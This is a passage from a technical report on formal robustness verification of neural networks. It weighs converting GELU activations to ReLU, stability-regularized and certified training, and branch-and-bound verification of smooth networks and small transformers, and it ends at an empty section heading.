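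The MLP is the most promising of the three. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the first-layer formula gives 35% unstable neurons at ε = 0.01, or about 90 out of 256, and later layers would probably have more. The six-layer MNIST network suggests an upper limit of around 65%, or 660 neurons in total. A few hundred unstable neurons is therefore plausible, and complete verifiers have handled that many. Pérez-Corral and colleagues also trained the MLP on Adult, a table of census records. A property for that data might involve changes to only one or two attributes, such as age, and the verifier could then split the inputs instead of the neurons.

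Liu and colleagues' results for ordinary networks suggest that r would be 2 or more for ResNet-18 with pixel changes of up to 2/255, which would make nearly every neuron unstable. Even r = 0.1 would leave about 44,000 unstable neurons. Lowering r to 0.1 would probably require a region 10 to 20 times smaller, with pixel changes of at most 0.2/255. An ordinary image file cannot represent such changes, because it stores brightness in steps of 1/255. Having only 500 unstable neurons would require an r of about 0.001, which corresponds to pixel changes of less than a hundredth of a step.

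Large networks can have few unstable neurons after suitable training. Tjeng and colleagues verified a certified-trained CIFAR-10 ResNet in an average of 15 seconds per image. Only 1,906 of its 107,496 ReLUs were unstable at a perturbation size of 8/255. However, the network misclassified 73% of the unperturbed test images.

### How to measure the real count

Measuring the real count would not be difficult. One would train a network with GELU and convert it, then train another of the same architecture with ReLU from scratch. A bound propagation tool would then count the unstable neurons in each layer for a few hundred correctly classified test images and several region sizes. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) uses the same kind of count to estimate how hard a problem is for branch-and-bound.

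Counting unstable neurons in the original GELU network requires a broader definition. *Clip-and-Verify* defines a neuron as unstable if there is any gap between the upper and lower sides of its relaxation, which makes almost every GELU neuron unstable. Counting the neurons in each network whose pre-activation bounds straddle zero would show whether conversion moves the pre-activations. Adding up the relaxation gaps would show how much easier the relaxation becomes.

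The computed count of unstable neurons is only an upper limit, and Zhong and colleagues prove that deciding whether a neuron is truly stable is NP-hard. A lower limit is easier to get by searching the region for inputs that turn a neuron on and others that turn it off, since any neuron with both is unstable. Better bounds could help the verifier if the two limits are far apart, but if they are close, only a smaller region or different weights would reduce the count.

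Zhong and colleagues needed only 3.5 seconds per property to compute bounds with CROWN and reduce a network of 286,820 ReLUs, about half as many as ResNet-18 has. The tighter α-CROWN ran out of memory on the same network, so a study of ResNet-18 might have to use CROWN's looser bounds. Running a complete verifier on the same images would show how many of the unstable neurons the verifier has to split.

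## Whether training for stability during conversion would help

A converted network probably has about as many unstable neurons as an ordinarily trained ReLU network, which for image classifiers is usually too many for a complete verifier to handle. Conversion already includes a round of fine-tuning, which could reduce the number if it used stability regularization, a term added to the training loss that penalizes unstable neurons. The experiments below all used networks that had ReLU from the start, so their results apply to conversion only by inference.

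### How the penalty works

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues introduced the penalty that later studies use as their baseline in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*. For a neuron whose pre-activation has lower bound l and upper bound u, the penalty is −tanh(1 + u · l). The product u · l is positive if both bounds have the same sign and negative if they straddle zero. The tanh function is a smooth substitute, between −1 and 1, for counting unstable neurons. A small change in the weights usually leaves the count the same, so the count would usually give training no gradient to follow.

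In the three-neuron example with inputs in [−1, 1], the stable neurons h1 and h3 have bounds [1, 5] and [−5, −1]. The bounds in each pair multiply to 5, so both penalties are very close to the minimum of −1. The unstable neuron h2 has bounds [−2, 2], which multiply to −4, so its penalty is tanh(3), or about 0.995. Training can therefore lower the total only by changing h2.

Gradient descent lowers the penalty by pulling u down and l up. The pull on u has strength |l| · (1 − tanh²(1 + u · l)), and the pull on l has the same strength with u in place of |l|. The bound closer to zero therefore feels the stronger pull. With bounds [−0.1, 2], the pull is about 1.1 on the lower bound and 0.06 on the upper one, so training tends to make the neuron always active. For symmetric bounds the two pulls are equal:

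| Bounds | u · l | Penalty | Pull on each bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.5, 0.5] | −0.25 | −0.64 | 0.30 |
| [−1, 1] | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| [−2, 2] | −4 | 0.995 | 0.02 |
| [−3, 3] | −9 | almost 1 | 0.000001 |
| [−10, 10] | −100 | almost 1 | less than 10^−84 |

The pull is strongest when the bounds are near ±1 and almost disappears when they are wide. Even for h2, it is only a fiftieth of the pull on a neuron with bounds of ±1. In single-precision arithmetic, the usual way of computing the gradient gives exactly zero once u · l falls below about −10, or, for symmetric bounds, once they are wider than about ±3.2.

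This could be a serious problem for a deep pretrained network. Interval bounds widen with every layer, so the penalty may give no gradient to most neurons beyond the first few layers, however large its weight in the loss. Training would first have to tighten the bounds in the early layers, which would narrow those in the next layers until the penalty produces gradients there too. A converted network would begin with these wide bounds, while a network trained with the penalty from the start may never develop them.

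### Computing the bounds during training

Linear programs are too slow to run at every training step, so Xiao and colleagues compute l and u with interval arithmetic. Interval arithmetic needs only matrix multiplications, and gradients can pass through them to the weights.

Interval bounds flag every unstable neuron, but they also cause some stable ones to be penalized. The second-layer neuron in the first section is stable, with a true range of [−4.5, −0.5], but its interval bounds were [−4.5, 1.5]. Its penalty is almost 1, as high as for a severely unstable neuron, and the penalty's gradient is close to zero.

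Xiao and colleagues also developed a tighter version that replaces each always-active neuron with its affine formula, so that terms can cancel. When the inputs stay within 0.1 of (0.5, −0.5), all the first-layer neurons in the example are stable, and the bounds on the second-layer neuron tighten from [−1.9, −1.1] to [−1.7, −1.3]. Over the full region, h2 is unstable, so nothing cancels and the bounds stay at [−4.5, 1.5]. The method therefore helps most in networks that are already fairly stable. It also takes so much more memory that, on CIFAR-10, the researchers had to reduce the number of images per training step from 128 to 16.

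### What the penalty achieved

Xiao and colleagues tested their methods on a small convolutional network for MNIST, with pixel changes of up to 0.1. They started with adversarial training, added one technique at a time, and checked each resulting network with the MILP verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. "Proved" is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. The time limit per image was one hour in the first row, which covers only 100 images, and two minutes in the other rows.

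| Training | Test accuracy | Unstable ReLUs | Proved | Mean solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 99.17% | 1,518 | 19.00% | 2,970 s |
| + penalty on weight size | 99.00% | 505 | 82.17% | 22.0 s |
| + removal of tiny weights | 98.99% | 503 | 89.13% | 11.7 s |
| + removal of rarely needed ReLUs | 98.94% | 278 | 91.58% | 6.4 s |
| + stability penalty | 98.68% | 101 | 94.33% | 0.5 s |

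Most of the speedup came before the stability penalty was added. In the second row, the loss includes the sum of the absolute weights, a standard technique that drives many weights to zero. Xiao and colleagues attribute the speedup to weight sparsity, since linear programs with fewer variables are easier to solve. But the number of unstable neurons also fell by two thirds, which is expected because smaller weights let pre-activations move less. The third row isolates the effect of sparsity better, because setting weights below 0.001 to zero nearly halved the solving time but hardly changed the number of unstable neurons.

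The stability penalty then made solving 13 times faster. For pixel changes of up to 0.2 and 0.3, solving was 8 and 4 times faster. These figures exclude the time the verifier spends computing bounds and building the problem, which was 5 to 10 seconds per image without the penalty and 4 to 5 seconds with it. With that time included, verification was only 2.4 to 3 times faster. A heavier penalty made solving 65 times faster than no penalty, but test accuracy fell by one percentage point.

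On CIFAR-10, the penalty reduced test accuracy much more. For pixel changes of up to 8/255, it cut the average number of unstable neurons from 666 to 54 and raised the share of images proved robust from 7.09% to 20.27%, but test accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45%. The penalty made robustness easier to verify, but it may also have made the network less robust. The share of images that are truly robust is between 7% (the share the verifier proved) and 31% (the share that withstood an attack) without the penalty, and between 20% and 23% with it.

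At 2/255, the penalty raised the share of images proved only from 45.53% to 45.93%, while test accuracy fell by 3.5 points. Certified training methods from the same year did better on CIFAR-10. In the comparison by Xiao and colleagues, the best of them reached 54% test accuracy with 35% of images proved, though for pixel changes slightly smaller than 8/255 and on only 500 images.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, Xiao and colleagues saved time by adding the penalty only in the last 20% of training. This is encouraging for conversion because it means the penalty is not needed from the start. But the last 20% was still 50 epochs, and it followed 200 epochs of adversarial training with a penalty on weight size. A converted network would have had neither the adversarial training nor the weight penalty.

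### Comparing activations instead of bounds

Liu and colleagues train for stability without computing bounds. Their method, neuron behavior consistency, takes a training image and searches the surrounding region for a second image that makes the neurons behave as differently as possible. The loss is lower when the two images produce similar outputs and similar pre-activations, measured by cosine similarity in each layer. Layers with fewer neurons get more weight in the loss, because restricting the large middle layers tends to reduce accuracy.

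This method does not apply a saturating function to wide bounds, so it can act on every layer of a deep network from the first step. But it compares only two points in the region, and cosine similarity is an imperfect substitute for comparing signs. In the three-neuron example, the inputs (0.2, −0.2) and (−1, 1) give pre-activations of (3, 0.4, −3) and (3, −2, −3). The cosine similarity of these pre-activations is 0.86 out of a maximum of 1, although h2 has changed sign.

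In an experiment that resembles conversion, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks. Besides adversarial training, they tried the stability penalty and neuron behavior consistency, tuning each method so that its final accuracy fell within a given range. The table compares these two for the smallest network, C1, and the largest, C3, again with pixel changes of up to 2/255.

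| Network | Fine-tuning | Test accuracy | Stable neurons | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | none | 77.6% | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| C1 | stability penalty, mild | 75.0% | 8.5% | 1.5% |
| C1 | consistency, mild | 75.0% | 46.3% | 33.0% |
| C1 | stability penalty, strong | 69.3% | 60.9% | 44.5% |
| C1 | consistency, strong | 69.0% | 77.6% | 46.0% |
| C3 | none | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| C3 | stability penalty, mild | 83.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
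| C3 | consistency, mild | 83.3% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| C3 | stability penalty, strong | 78.0% | 21.9% | 2.5% |
| C3 | consistency, strong | 77.0% | 80.1% | 25.5% |

Fine-tuning can therefore make an ordinarily trained ReLU network much more stable, which is the most important result here for conversion. When accuracy had to stay within one to three points of the original, the stability penalty had almost no effect. Its gradient may have vanished on wide bounds, or the researchers may have had to set its weight very low to preserve accuracy. Neuron behavior consistency did far better on C1 at the same accuracy. On C3, it had much effect only when accuracy fell by about seven points.

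The best version of C3 still had about 12,400 unstable neurons out of 62,464. α,β-CROWN proved a quarter of the properties, far more than would be expected from that count alone. Neuron behavior consistency also trains for robustness, which widens the margins, so many of these proofs probably needed little splitting. But an attack failed on 67% of test images, so many of the unproved properties may be true.

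Making more neurons stable doesn't always produce more proofs. Liu and colleagues varied the weight of their consistency term on C1. As the stable share rose from 42% to 61%, the proved share rose from 22% to 34%, but when the stable share reached 74%, the proved share fell to 32%. Accuracy fell throughout. In another experiment, they combined the stability penalty with their own method, training C3 for pixel changes of up to 8/255 and testing it at 4/255. The stable share rose from 3% to 79%, but the proved share rose only from 1% to 6%, and test accuracy fell by 13 points.

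### Changing neurons directly

Penalties use gradients to make neurons stable, but one can also edit the neurons directly. Xiao and colleagues replaced a ReLU with the identity function if it was active on more than 90% of training images, and with zero if it was inactive on more than 90%. A verifier never needs to split an edited neuron, whatever its bounds are. With this change, reported in the fourth row of their MNIST table, the number of unstable neurons fell from 503 to 278 and accuracy fell by only 0.05 points.

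Xu, Mozumder and colleagues (2024), in *Training for Verification*, tested two other ways of editing neurons. Bias shaping shifts the constant in a neuron's affine map just enough to move the nearer bound to zero. For example, adding 0.1 to the constant of a neuron with bounds [−0.1, 2] changes them to [0, 2.1], which makes the neuron stable. Stable pruning deletes neurons whose upper bound is only slightly above zero. Both methods change a few per cent of the unstable neurons at a time, every 5 to 50 training steps, and rely on the ordinary training in between to compensate for the changes.

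The study compared these methods and the stability penalty on three networks and three verifiers, combining each method with six ways of estimating which neurons are unstable. Without loss of accuracy, the stability penalty raised the share of stable neurons by 26 percentage points in an MNIST network with two layers of 256 neurons, and by 55 points in one with six layers. The best combinations let a verifier solve up to 5.9 times as many problems, or solve them up to 14 times faster.

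The baseline had no adversarial training, and in that respect these results are more relevant to converted networks than those of Xiao and colleagues. But the regions were small, with pixel changes of at most 0.02 on MNIST and about half a brightness step on CIFAR-10. At that size, nearly all the neurons in the CIFAR-10 network were already stable, and the best method added about one percentage point.

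Tighter bounds did not make the penalty work better. The most precise estimator increased training time more than fivefold, and the two most precise ones were impractical for the convolutional network. The best results came from simple intervals, a somewhat tighter symbolic version of them, and an estimator that uses only the pre-activations of the training images. Fine-tuning during conversion might therefore not need bounds that are slow to compute, although the networks in this study were small and trained from scratch.

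Linearity grafting, a method from 2022, goes further and replaces selected ReLUs with linear functions. Later papers disagree about which neurons it selects. Liu and colleagues say it selects unstable ones, while Xu, Mozumder and colleagues say it selects ones that are probably stable and active, and report that verifiers need to be modified to benefit from the linear neurons.

Of these methods, grafting is the most similar to conversion, because it also swaps one activation function for another and relies on the remaining weights to compensate. Duong and colleagues object that such methods do not verify the original network. This objection matters less for conversion, since proofs about a converted network already don't apply to the original. A converter could therefore replace each GELU with the identity where the pre-activation is nearly always positive, zero where it is nearly always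 strongly negative, and ReLU where the bend matters. This would remove some unstable neurons before fine-tuning. How many it could remove without hurting accuracy would depend on how evenly each neuron's pre-activations fall on either side of zero.

### Certified training

Certified training trains for the property rather than for stable neurons. Its simplest form propagates intervals through the network and computes the loss on the worst outputs those intervals allow. This can make a property provable without stabilizing any neurons. In the running example, the output is y = ReLU(h1) − ReLU(h2), and intervals give y ≥ −1, which is too weak to prove y ≥ 0.5. If training reduces the weight of the second neuron from 1 to 0.25, the interval bound becomes 1 − 0.25 · 2 = 0.5, which proves the property without a split, although h2 is as unstable as before.

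With this approach, loose intervals exaggerate the worst case, so training restricts the network more than necessary. A method called SABR responds to this by propagating a smaller region than the one to be verified. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2024) instead uses zonotopes, many-sided shapes that enclose the possible outputs more tightly than a box. The method computes a separate gradient for each possible output and pulls all the outputs toward the centre of the zonotope. This shrinks the set of outputs, with the aim of producing a network that a fast verifier can handle without splitting.

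Liu and colleagues compared SABR with neuron behavior consistency on 50 properties per network. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 the two were close. SABR had 60% test accuracy and 50% of properties proved, and consistency had 62% and 54%. On MNIST, SABR reached only 89% accuracy and 22% proved, while consistency reached 98% and 100%. The SABR run on MNIST was probably poorly tuned and is weak evidence about certified training in general, since Xiao and colleagues list a certified method from 2018 with 99% accuracy and 97% proved at the same perturbation size.

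A network trained for one verification method may also be hard to verify with another. Xiao and colleagues cite two certified methods that each proved less than 10% of images robust on networks trained for the other. Complete verifiers avoid this problem in principle, because they can split where the bounds are too loose.

The CORA benchmark from the verification competition contains networks with the same architecture trained in three ways: ordinary training, interval-based certified training and set-based training. Comparing results across the three could show how much training matters, but the 2025 totals that Kaulen and colleagues report combine them.

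Six tools proved between 19 and 22 properties each, even though their performance elsewhere differs widely. One of them, nnenum, proved 19 properties but found only four counterexamples. The benchmark therefore seems to contain a small group of properties that almost any tool can prove, and very few that only a stronger search can prove. This would make sense if most of the proofs came from networks trained with the two kinds of certified training, but the totals are not enough to confirm it. The organisers publish each tool's results for every instance, so it should be possible to separate the proofs by training method.

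### Adding stability training to conversion

The simplest design keeps the ordinary fine-tuning loss and adds two terms, one for robustness and one for stability:

loss = task loss + a · robustness loss + b · average stability penalty

The robustness term is necessary because stability cannot make a false property true. Without it, the verifier might only find counterexamples faster, even if the converted network were perfectly stable. Adversarial training would be the usual choice, but with a ten-step search for the worst image, each training step takes about eleven forward and backward passes instead of one.

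The penalty should be averaged over neurons because the networks differ so much in size. Xiao and colleagues add up the penalties of all neurons and multiply the sum by 0.00012 on MNIST. For a network with 4,804 ReLUs, that adds at most about 0.6 to the loss. For the 557,000 ReLUs of a converted ResNet-18, the same weight would add up to 67 and overwhelm the task loss. Averaging within each layer would also let smaller layers count for more, as in Liu and colleagues' method.

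Fine-tuning could start with a very small region and enlarge it gradually. Bounds are narrow when the region is small, so the penalty would have a usable gradient in more layers, and training could try to keep the neurons in those layers stable as the region grows. Xiao and colleagues strengthen their adversarial examples over the first half of training, though for a different reason. Another option is to divide each neuron's bounds by the typical size of its pre-activation before computing the penalty. Training with the penalty could also begin before the swap to ReLU, because the penalty depends only on the pre-activation bounds, and interval bounds are easy to compute for GELU.

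The final region should match the properties one intends to verify. If it is too small, neurons may no longer be stable at the size being verified. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, C3 trained with the stability penalty for changes of up to 8/255 had 44% stable neurons at 2/255 and almost none at 8/255. If the region is too large, accuracy falls without any benefit. C1 trained with their own method had 52% test accuracy when trained for 8/255, compared with 69% to 75% for 2/255.

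Simple interval bounds need little extra memory, since training stores only two more numbers per neuron. Memory would be a problem for the tighter version by Xiao and colleagues in larger networks, because it expresses neurons as functions of the network's inputs. For a single ResNet-18 layer with 65,536 neurons and an image with 3,072 input values, this requires about 200 million coefficients, which take 0.8 gigabytes per image if stored in full. Neuron behavior consistency avoids this memory use, and its search for a second image can replace ordinary adversarial training.

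The biggest uncertainty is whether a short fine-tuning run can change the inherited weights enough. Recovering accuracy takes as little as one epoch because the weights hardly need to change, but stability requires them to change a lot. The runs that produced large gains were much longer. Xiao and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs without the penalty and then 50 with it, and most runs by Liu and colleagues lasted 400 epochs. A conversion that includes stability training would probably need tens of epochs, each requiring several times the usual computation.

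Stability training would probably help the converted MLP more than a converted ResNet-18. Suppose 65% of the MLP's 1,024 neurons are unstable. If training reduced this by 55 percentage points, as in the six-layer MNIST network of Xu, Mozumder and colleagues, only about 100 unstable neurons would remain, well within what complete verifiers can handle. For a converted ResNet-18, matching the best result on C3 would still leave 20% of the neurons unstable, or about 111,000. A verifier might prove some properties that hold by wide margins, but it could not search many combinations of neuron states.

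This weakens the case for conversion itself. Converting a network preserves what it learned in a training run that took a lot of compute, but an MLP with 1,024 neurons takes little compute to train from scratch with ReLU and a stability penalty. A fair test would compare four networks of the same architecture and similar accuracy: one converted in the usual way, one converted with adversarial training, one converted with adversarial training and a stability term, and one trained from scratch with adversarial training and a stability term. If the third had no more proofs than the fourth for the same amount of computation, conversion would offer no advantage at that size. Conversion could still be worthwhile if the full training data are no longer available, or if much of a small network's accuracy comes from pretraining on a larger dataset.

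## Whether verifying the original smooth network directly works as well

Conversion requires further training and usually loses some accuracy, and any proof applies only to the converted network. Verifying the original network avoids these problems, so conversion is worthwhile only if verifiers do clearly better on the ReLU version. The main tool for testing direct verification is GenBaB, a branch-and-bound method for smooth functions that Shi and colleagues built into α,β-CROWN.

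### How GenBaB splits a smooth function

GenBaB uses the same branch-and-bound loop as a verifier that splits on ReLUs, but with different bounds and split points. When a GELU's input range straddles zero, it uses the line through the curve's two endpoints as the upper bound and a tangent as the lower bound. Many tangents are valid, so the verifier adjusts the point of contact by gradient steps to make the bound on the network's output as tight as possible.

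For a smooth function, the midpoint of the range is often a poor place to split. For a GELU with inputs in [−1, 4], the midpoint is 1.5, which leaves the whole bend around zero in the left part, where the upper and lower lines are still 0.47 apart. A split at zero leaves a gap of at most 0.17. GenBaB chooses its split points in advance by trying candidates in steps of 0.01 and keeping the one that minimizes the area between the lines on both sides. It stores these points in a table, which took 82 seconds to compute for GELU and is reused for every later property of the same model.

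The verifier also has to choose which neuron to split. Computing the new output bound for every possible split would take too long, so GenBaB saves each neuron's linear bounds in terms of the network's inputs during the first pass, then reuses them to estimate the effect of each split.

### What splitting leaves over

In the running example with GELU, the output is y = GELU(h1) − GELU(h2), and the property is again y ≥ 0.5. The relaxed bound before any split is −0.11, compared with 0 for ReLU. Splitting h2 at zero raises the bound to 0.84, which proves the property, so GELU needs no more splits than ReLU here. This bound equals the true minimum. The worst input, x1 = x2 = −1, gives h2 = 0, and the relaxation's upper line touches the GELU curve there.

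The worst input usually lies inside a piece, where the lines do not touch the curve. Suppose a network contains h2 twice and subtracts one activated copy from the other. The output is always zero. A verifier could cancel two identical neurons, but it would face the same difficulty with two that are merely similar. If it encloses each copy separately and cuts the range [−2, 2] into equal pieces, its best lower bounds on the output are:

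| Pieces | With ReLU | With GELU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −0.95 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.15 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.075 |
| 8 | 0 | −0.023 |
| 16 | 0 | −0.006 |

One split makes the ReLU bound exact. With GELU, once the pieces are small enough, halving their width divides the error by about four, but the error never reaches zero. Sixteen pieces are enough to prove that the output stays above −0.01, but no finite number can prove the true claim that it is at least 0.

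The guarantee for smooth networks is therefore weaker than completeness. If a property holds with some margin, a finite proof exists because the bounds approach the true values as the pieces shrink, but if it holds with no margin, the search may run forever. This matches Isac and colleagues' theoretical result that the difference between smooth and piecewise-linear networks mattered only when no error was allowed. Kaulen and colleagues report that PyRAT's developers describe their tool as sound in general but complete only for ReLU networks.

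Small margins also take more computation. For a neuron like h2, a margin 100 times smaller requires about ten times as many pieces, whereas a ReLU never needs more than two. If several neurons matter equally, these factors of ten multiply.

### Conversion concentrates the error

Conversion also makes stable neurons exact, but the benefit is limited because GELU is already nearly linear away from zero. In the running example, the upper and lower lines enclosing each of GELU(h1) and GELU(h3) can be within 0.08 of each other, compared with 0.95 for h2. Near zero, GELU can be easier to enclose than ReLU, which has a sharp corner there. On [−0.1, 0.1], the gap between the lines is 0.004 for GELU and 0.05 for ReLU.

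These effects roughly cancel. The earlier estimate assumes that pre-activations follow a standard normal distribution and that each can move by up to r. At r = 0.1, the average gap per neuron is about 0.0027 with ReLU and 0.0022 with GELU. At r = 1, it is about 0.24 and 0.21. Conversion therefore hardly changes the total error before the search starts, at least under this simple model.

Converting the network to ReLU changes which neurons contribute error. At r = 0.1, all of the ReLU error comes from the 8% of neurons that are unstable, and splitting one of them removes its share completely. With GELU, the error is spread over many more neurons, and each split removes only part of a neuron's share. This gives ReLU an advantage if the search has time to split most of the unstable neurons that affect the property. In a network with 50,000 unstable neurons, the verifier runs out of time long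 before that, and its bounds may be no better than those for the original network.

### Results for smooth activations

Shi and colleagues adversarially trained fully connected networks with four activation functions on CIFAR-10, then tried to verify their robustness to pixel changes of up to 1/255. They discarded images that basic CROWN could prove robust or on which an attack succeeded, and kept up to 100 of the rest per network. The time limit was five minutes per image. In the table, 4 × 100 means four layers with 100 neurons each. "Basic splitting" means a search that always splits at the midpoint and chooses neurons with an adaptation of the older BaBSR rule.

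| Activation | Network | Proved without splitting | Basic splitting | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 4 × 100 | 28 | 34 | 58 |
| Sigmoid | 4 × 500 | 16 | 19 | 24 |
| Sigmoid | 6 × 100 | 43 | 44 | 64 |
| Sigmoid | 6 × 200 | 39 | 41 | 50 |
| Tanh | 4 × 100 | 25 | 34 | 49 |
| Tanh | 6 × 100 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Sine | 4 × 100 | 4 | 9 | 60 |
| Sine | 4 × 200 | 2 | 8 | 35 |
| Sine | 4 × 500 | 4 | 7 | 22 |
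| GELU | 4 × 100 | 44 | 64 | 82 |
| GELU | 4 × 200 | 33 | 54 | 65 |
| GELU | 4 × 500 | 27 | 39 | 39 |

Splitting works on GELU networks. It nearly doubled the number of proofs on the smallest one, and raised it from 24 to 74 on a small GELU ResNet with pixel changes of up to 2/255. But the benefit shrinks as networks grow. With 500 neurons per layer, GenBaB's method of choosing neurons and split points produced no more proofs than basic splitting.

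Splitting also helps less on larger input regions. For the 4 × 100 GELU network, it raised the number of proofs from 39 to 65 at 2/255, but only from 34 to 35 at 8/255.

Networks without robust training gained the least. On eight sigmoid and tanh networks for MNIST, taken from earlier studies, splitting raised the total number of proofs from 553 to 585. Attacks failed on 766 images, so at most 766 could be proved robust. Shi and colleagues suggest that the initial bounds on the hardest of these networks were too loose for splitting to help, possibly because the networks were not trained for robustness. A pretrained GELU network and its converted version would probably both have the same problem.

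### The missing comparison with ReLU

None of the ReLU networks in these experiments has the same layers and training as a GELU network. Shi and colleagues copied the architecture of their GELU ResNet from an earlier ReLU model, but they report no ReLU result for comparison. They also tested a small convolutional ReLU network, on which α,β-CROWN verified 46% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. That figure includes both easy and hard images, so it is not comparable with the GELU results.

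Even the rows of the table are hard to compare, because each network has its own set of images and the filter removes those that basic CROWN can verify on that network. If GELU networks are easier to bound, the filter removes more of their images and leaves a harder set. The 82 proofs for GELU and 58 for sigmoid therefore do not show how much easier GELU is. The results do show that methods other than a complete search over ReLUs can prove some properties that simple bounds cannot.

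A fair test would run α,β-CROWN on a GELU network and on its converted version, with the same unfiltered images and time limit. It should count only proofs on images that both networks classify correctly, and report each network's accuracy separately. The MLP of Pérez-Corral and colleagues would be a good candidate because it is small enough that verifying either version should be feasible. A third network, trained with ReLU from scratch, would show whether any difference comes from the activation function or from the extra fine-tuning.

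### Small vision transformers

Transformers are a harder case for conversion because attention stays nonlinear. Shi and colleagues tested four vision transformers, each with one or two layers, whose feed-forward blocks already used ReLU. They compared a search that splits only the ReLUs with the full GenBaB search, which can also split the inputs of products, divisions and exponentials.

| Layers, heads | No splitting | ReLUs only | All operations | Possibly robust |
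|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 1 | 47 | 49 | 67 |
| 1, 6 | 3 | 70 | 72 | 92 |
| 2, 3 | 11 | 63 | 65 | 72 |
| 2, 6 | 7 | 55 | 56 | 69 |

Splitting the ReLUs accounted for 213 of the 220 additional proofs. This is the best evidence for using ReLU in a transformer, because it shows that a verifier can gain a lot from splitting ReLUs even when the rest of the network is not piecewise linear. But there was no GELU version, and splitting the GELUs might have worked nearly as well. DeepT, a verifier that was designed for transformers and does not split, proved two properties across the four networks.

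The verification competition has a similar benchmark, proposed by the α,β-CROWN team. Its two networks have two and three layers, three attention heads and between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. They use batch normalization instead of layer normalization, which removes one source of curvature. Both networks had adversarial training, one with a small certified-training term added, and they classify about 60% and 62% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

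Each property allows pixel changes of up to 1/255 and has a time limit of 100 seconds. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025, α,β-CROWN proved 125 of the 200 properties, PyRAT 83 and NeuralSAT 67. No tool found a counterexample. This was expected because the proposers had removed images on which a strong attack succeeded.

In the same year, α,β-CROWN found no counterexample for 171 properties of the CIFAR-100 ResNets and proved 100 of them. That is a similar share, but the ResNets are ReLU networks with at least 30 times as many parameters. Part of the difference comes from training the ResNets with CROWN bounds, so attention does not explain all of it. The transformers are also very small. They split a CIFAR-10 image into 4 or 16 patches, each 16 or 8 pixels wide, while DeiT-Tiny normally handles 196 patches in 12 layers.

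### What limits precision once the activation is ReLU

If attention accounts for most of the remaining error, replacing the activation function cannot help much. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) partially tests this. Its method, BuFFeT, tightens only the bounds on the products in attention, in transformers whose feed-forward blocks already use ReLU.

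A product xy forms a saddle-shaped surface, which a verifier has to enclose between planes. If x and y both lie in [−1, 1], the planes −x − y − 1 and x + y − 1 fit equally well below the surface. At the centre, both equal −1, while the product is 0. An earlier method from 2020 always uses the first plane. BuFFeT starts from the larger of the two, written as the first plane plus the ReLU of their difference. It then relaxes this ReLU with an adjustable slope, giving a blend of the two planes. One version of BuFFeT sets the slope by a simple rule, and another optimizes it by gradient descent.

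*Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, by Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), uses the same kind of blend and notes that every blend has the same average error, so adjusting the blend only moves the error to inputs where it affects the property less.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao tested BuFFeT on sentiment classifiers with one to six layers and on TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. They varied the embedding of one word and searched for the largest change for which they could still prove that the label would stay the same. BuFFeT hardly improved on the 2020 method with one layer, but with six layers the optimized version proved robustness for changes 3.6 times as large at best. For TinyBERT, the best improvement was about 2.7 times. The search was also slower, averaging 974 seconds instead of 11 for the six-layer models on one dataset.

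Huang and colleagues found smaller gains in models with one to three layers, where their blended bounds increased the average provable change by 0.3% to 10%. But they too found that the bounds inside the network improved more in deeper layers. Both studies use the 2020 method as their baseline. GenBaB already blended the two planes in the same way, so the improvement over current tools is probably smaller than these figures.

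The results suggest that the main obstacle changes with depth. Splitting ReLUs was enough for most of the proofs in transformers with one or two layers, but in deeper ones the products in attention cause much of the lost precision. This conclusion is tentative because the shallow models were adversarially trained image classifiers, while the deeper ones classified text.

Splitting is also poorly suited to products. In the six-layer models, each attention score is a sum of 64 products. If all 64 contribute equally to the error, halving the range of one factor halves the error of one product and reduces the score's total error by less than 1%. GenBaB's results on two CIFAR-10 LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that multiply activations together and contain no ReLU, are consistent with this. Splitting raised the number of proofs only from 16 to 20 out of 100 on one network and from 9 to 14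 out of 100 on the other.

BuFFeT and the method of Huang and colleagues are incomplete. Huang and colleagues write that exact methods do not yet scale to transformers the size of BERT. Converting the feed-forward blocks to ReLU would not make exact methods scale to that size.

### When conversion is worth its cost

Conversion helps most when the converted network is piecewise linear throughout and has few unstable neurons, at most a few hundred on current evidence. A verifier can then split most of the neurons that matter and prove properties that hold only narrowly, where a search over GELUs would need more and more pieces. MILP solvers and other exact tools that do not accept smooth functions also work on such networks. A small converted MLP could meet these conditions, especially after stability training.

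Conversion is much less useful when only a few inputs vary, because the verifier can split the input region, which tightens the bounds for smooth functions too. One competition benchmark contains image generators joined to networks that estimate a distance from the generated image. Some include vision transformers, and the largest have 68 million parameters, but only five inputs vary. Three tools settled all 21 properties in 2025.

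A converted ResNet-18 with ordinary training probably has too many unstable neurons for exactness to matter, and verifying the original GELU network directly may work about as well. A converted transformer also loses exactness, though its ReLUs may still be useful places to split.

It therefore makes sense to run GenBaB on the original network first. Any proof then applies to the network in use, and any counterexample shows a fault that conversion might hide without fixing. If the search times out, counting the unstable neurons in a copy quickly converted to ReLU would show whether a complete verifier has a realistic chance of doing better.

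## Whether conversion changes anything for language models

Most of the large published conversions are of language models, but a complete verifier is very unlikely to finish verifying any of them. Mirzadeh and colleagues point out that Meta's OPT models needed no conversion because they have used ReLU from the start, and between 96% and 97% of the feed-forward activations are zero in the versions they measured. Yet Huang and colleagues wrote in 2026 that exact methods do not scale even to BERT, which is smaller than any of those versions.

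### Counting the neurons

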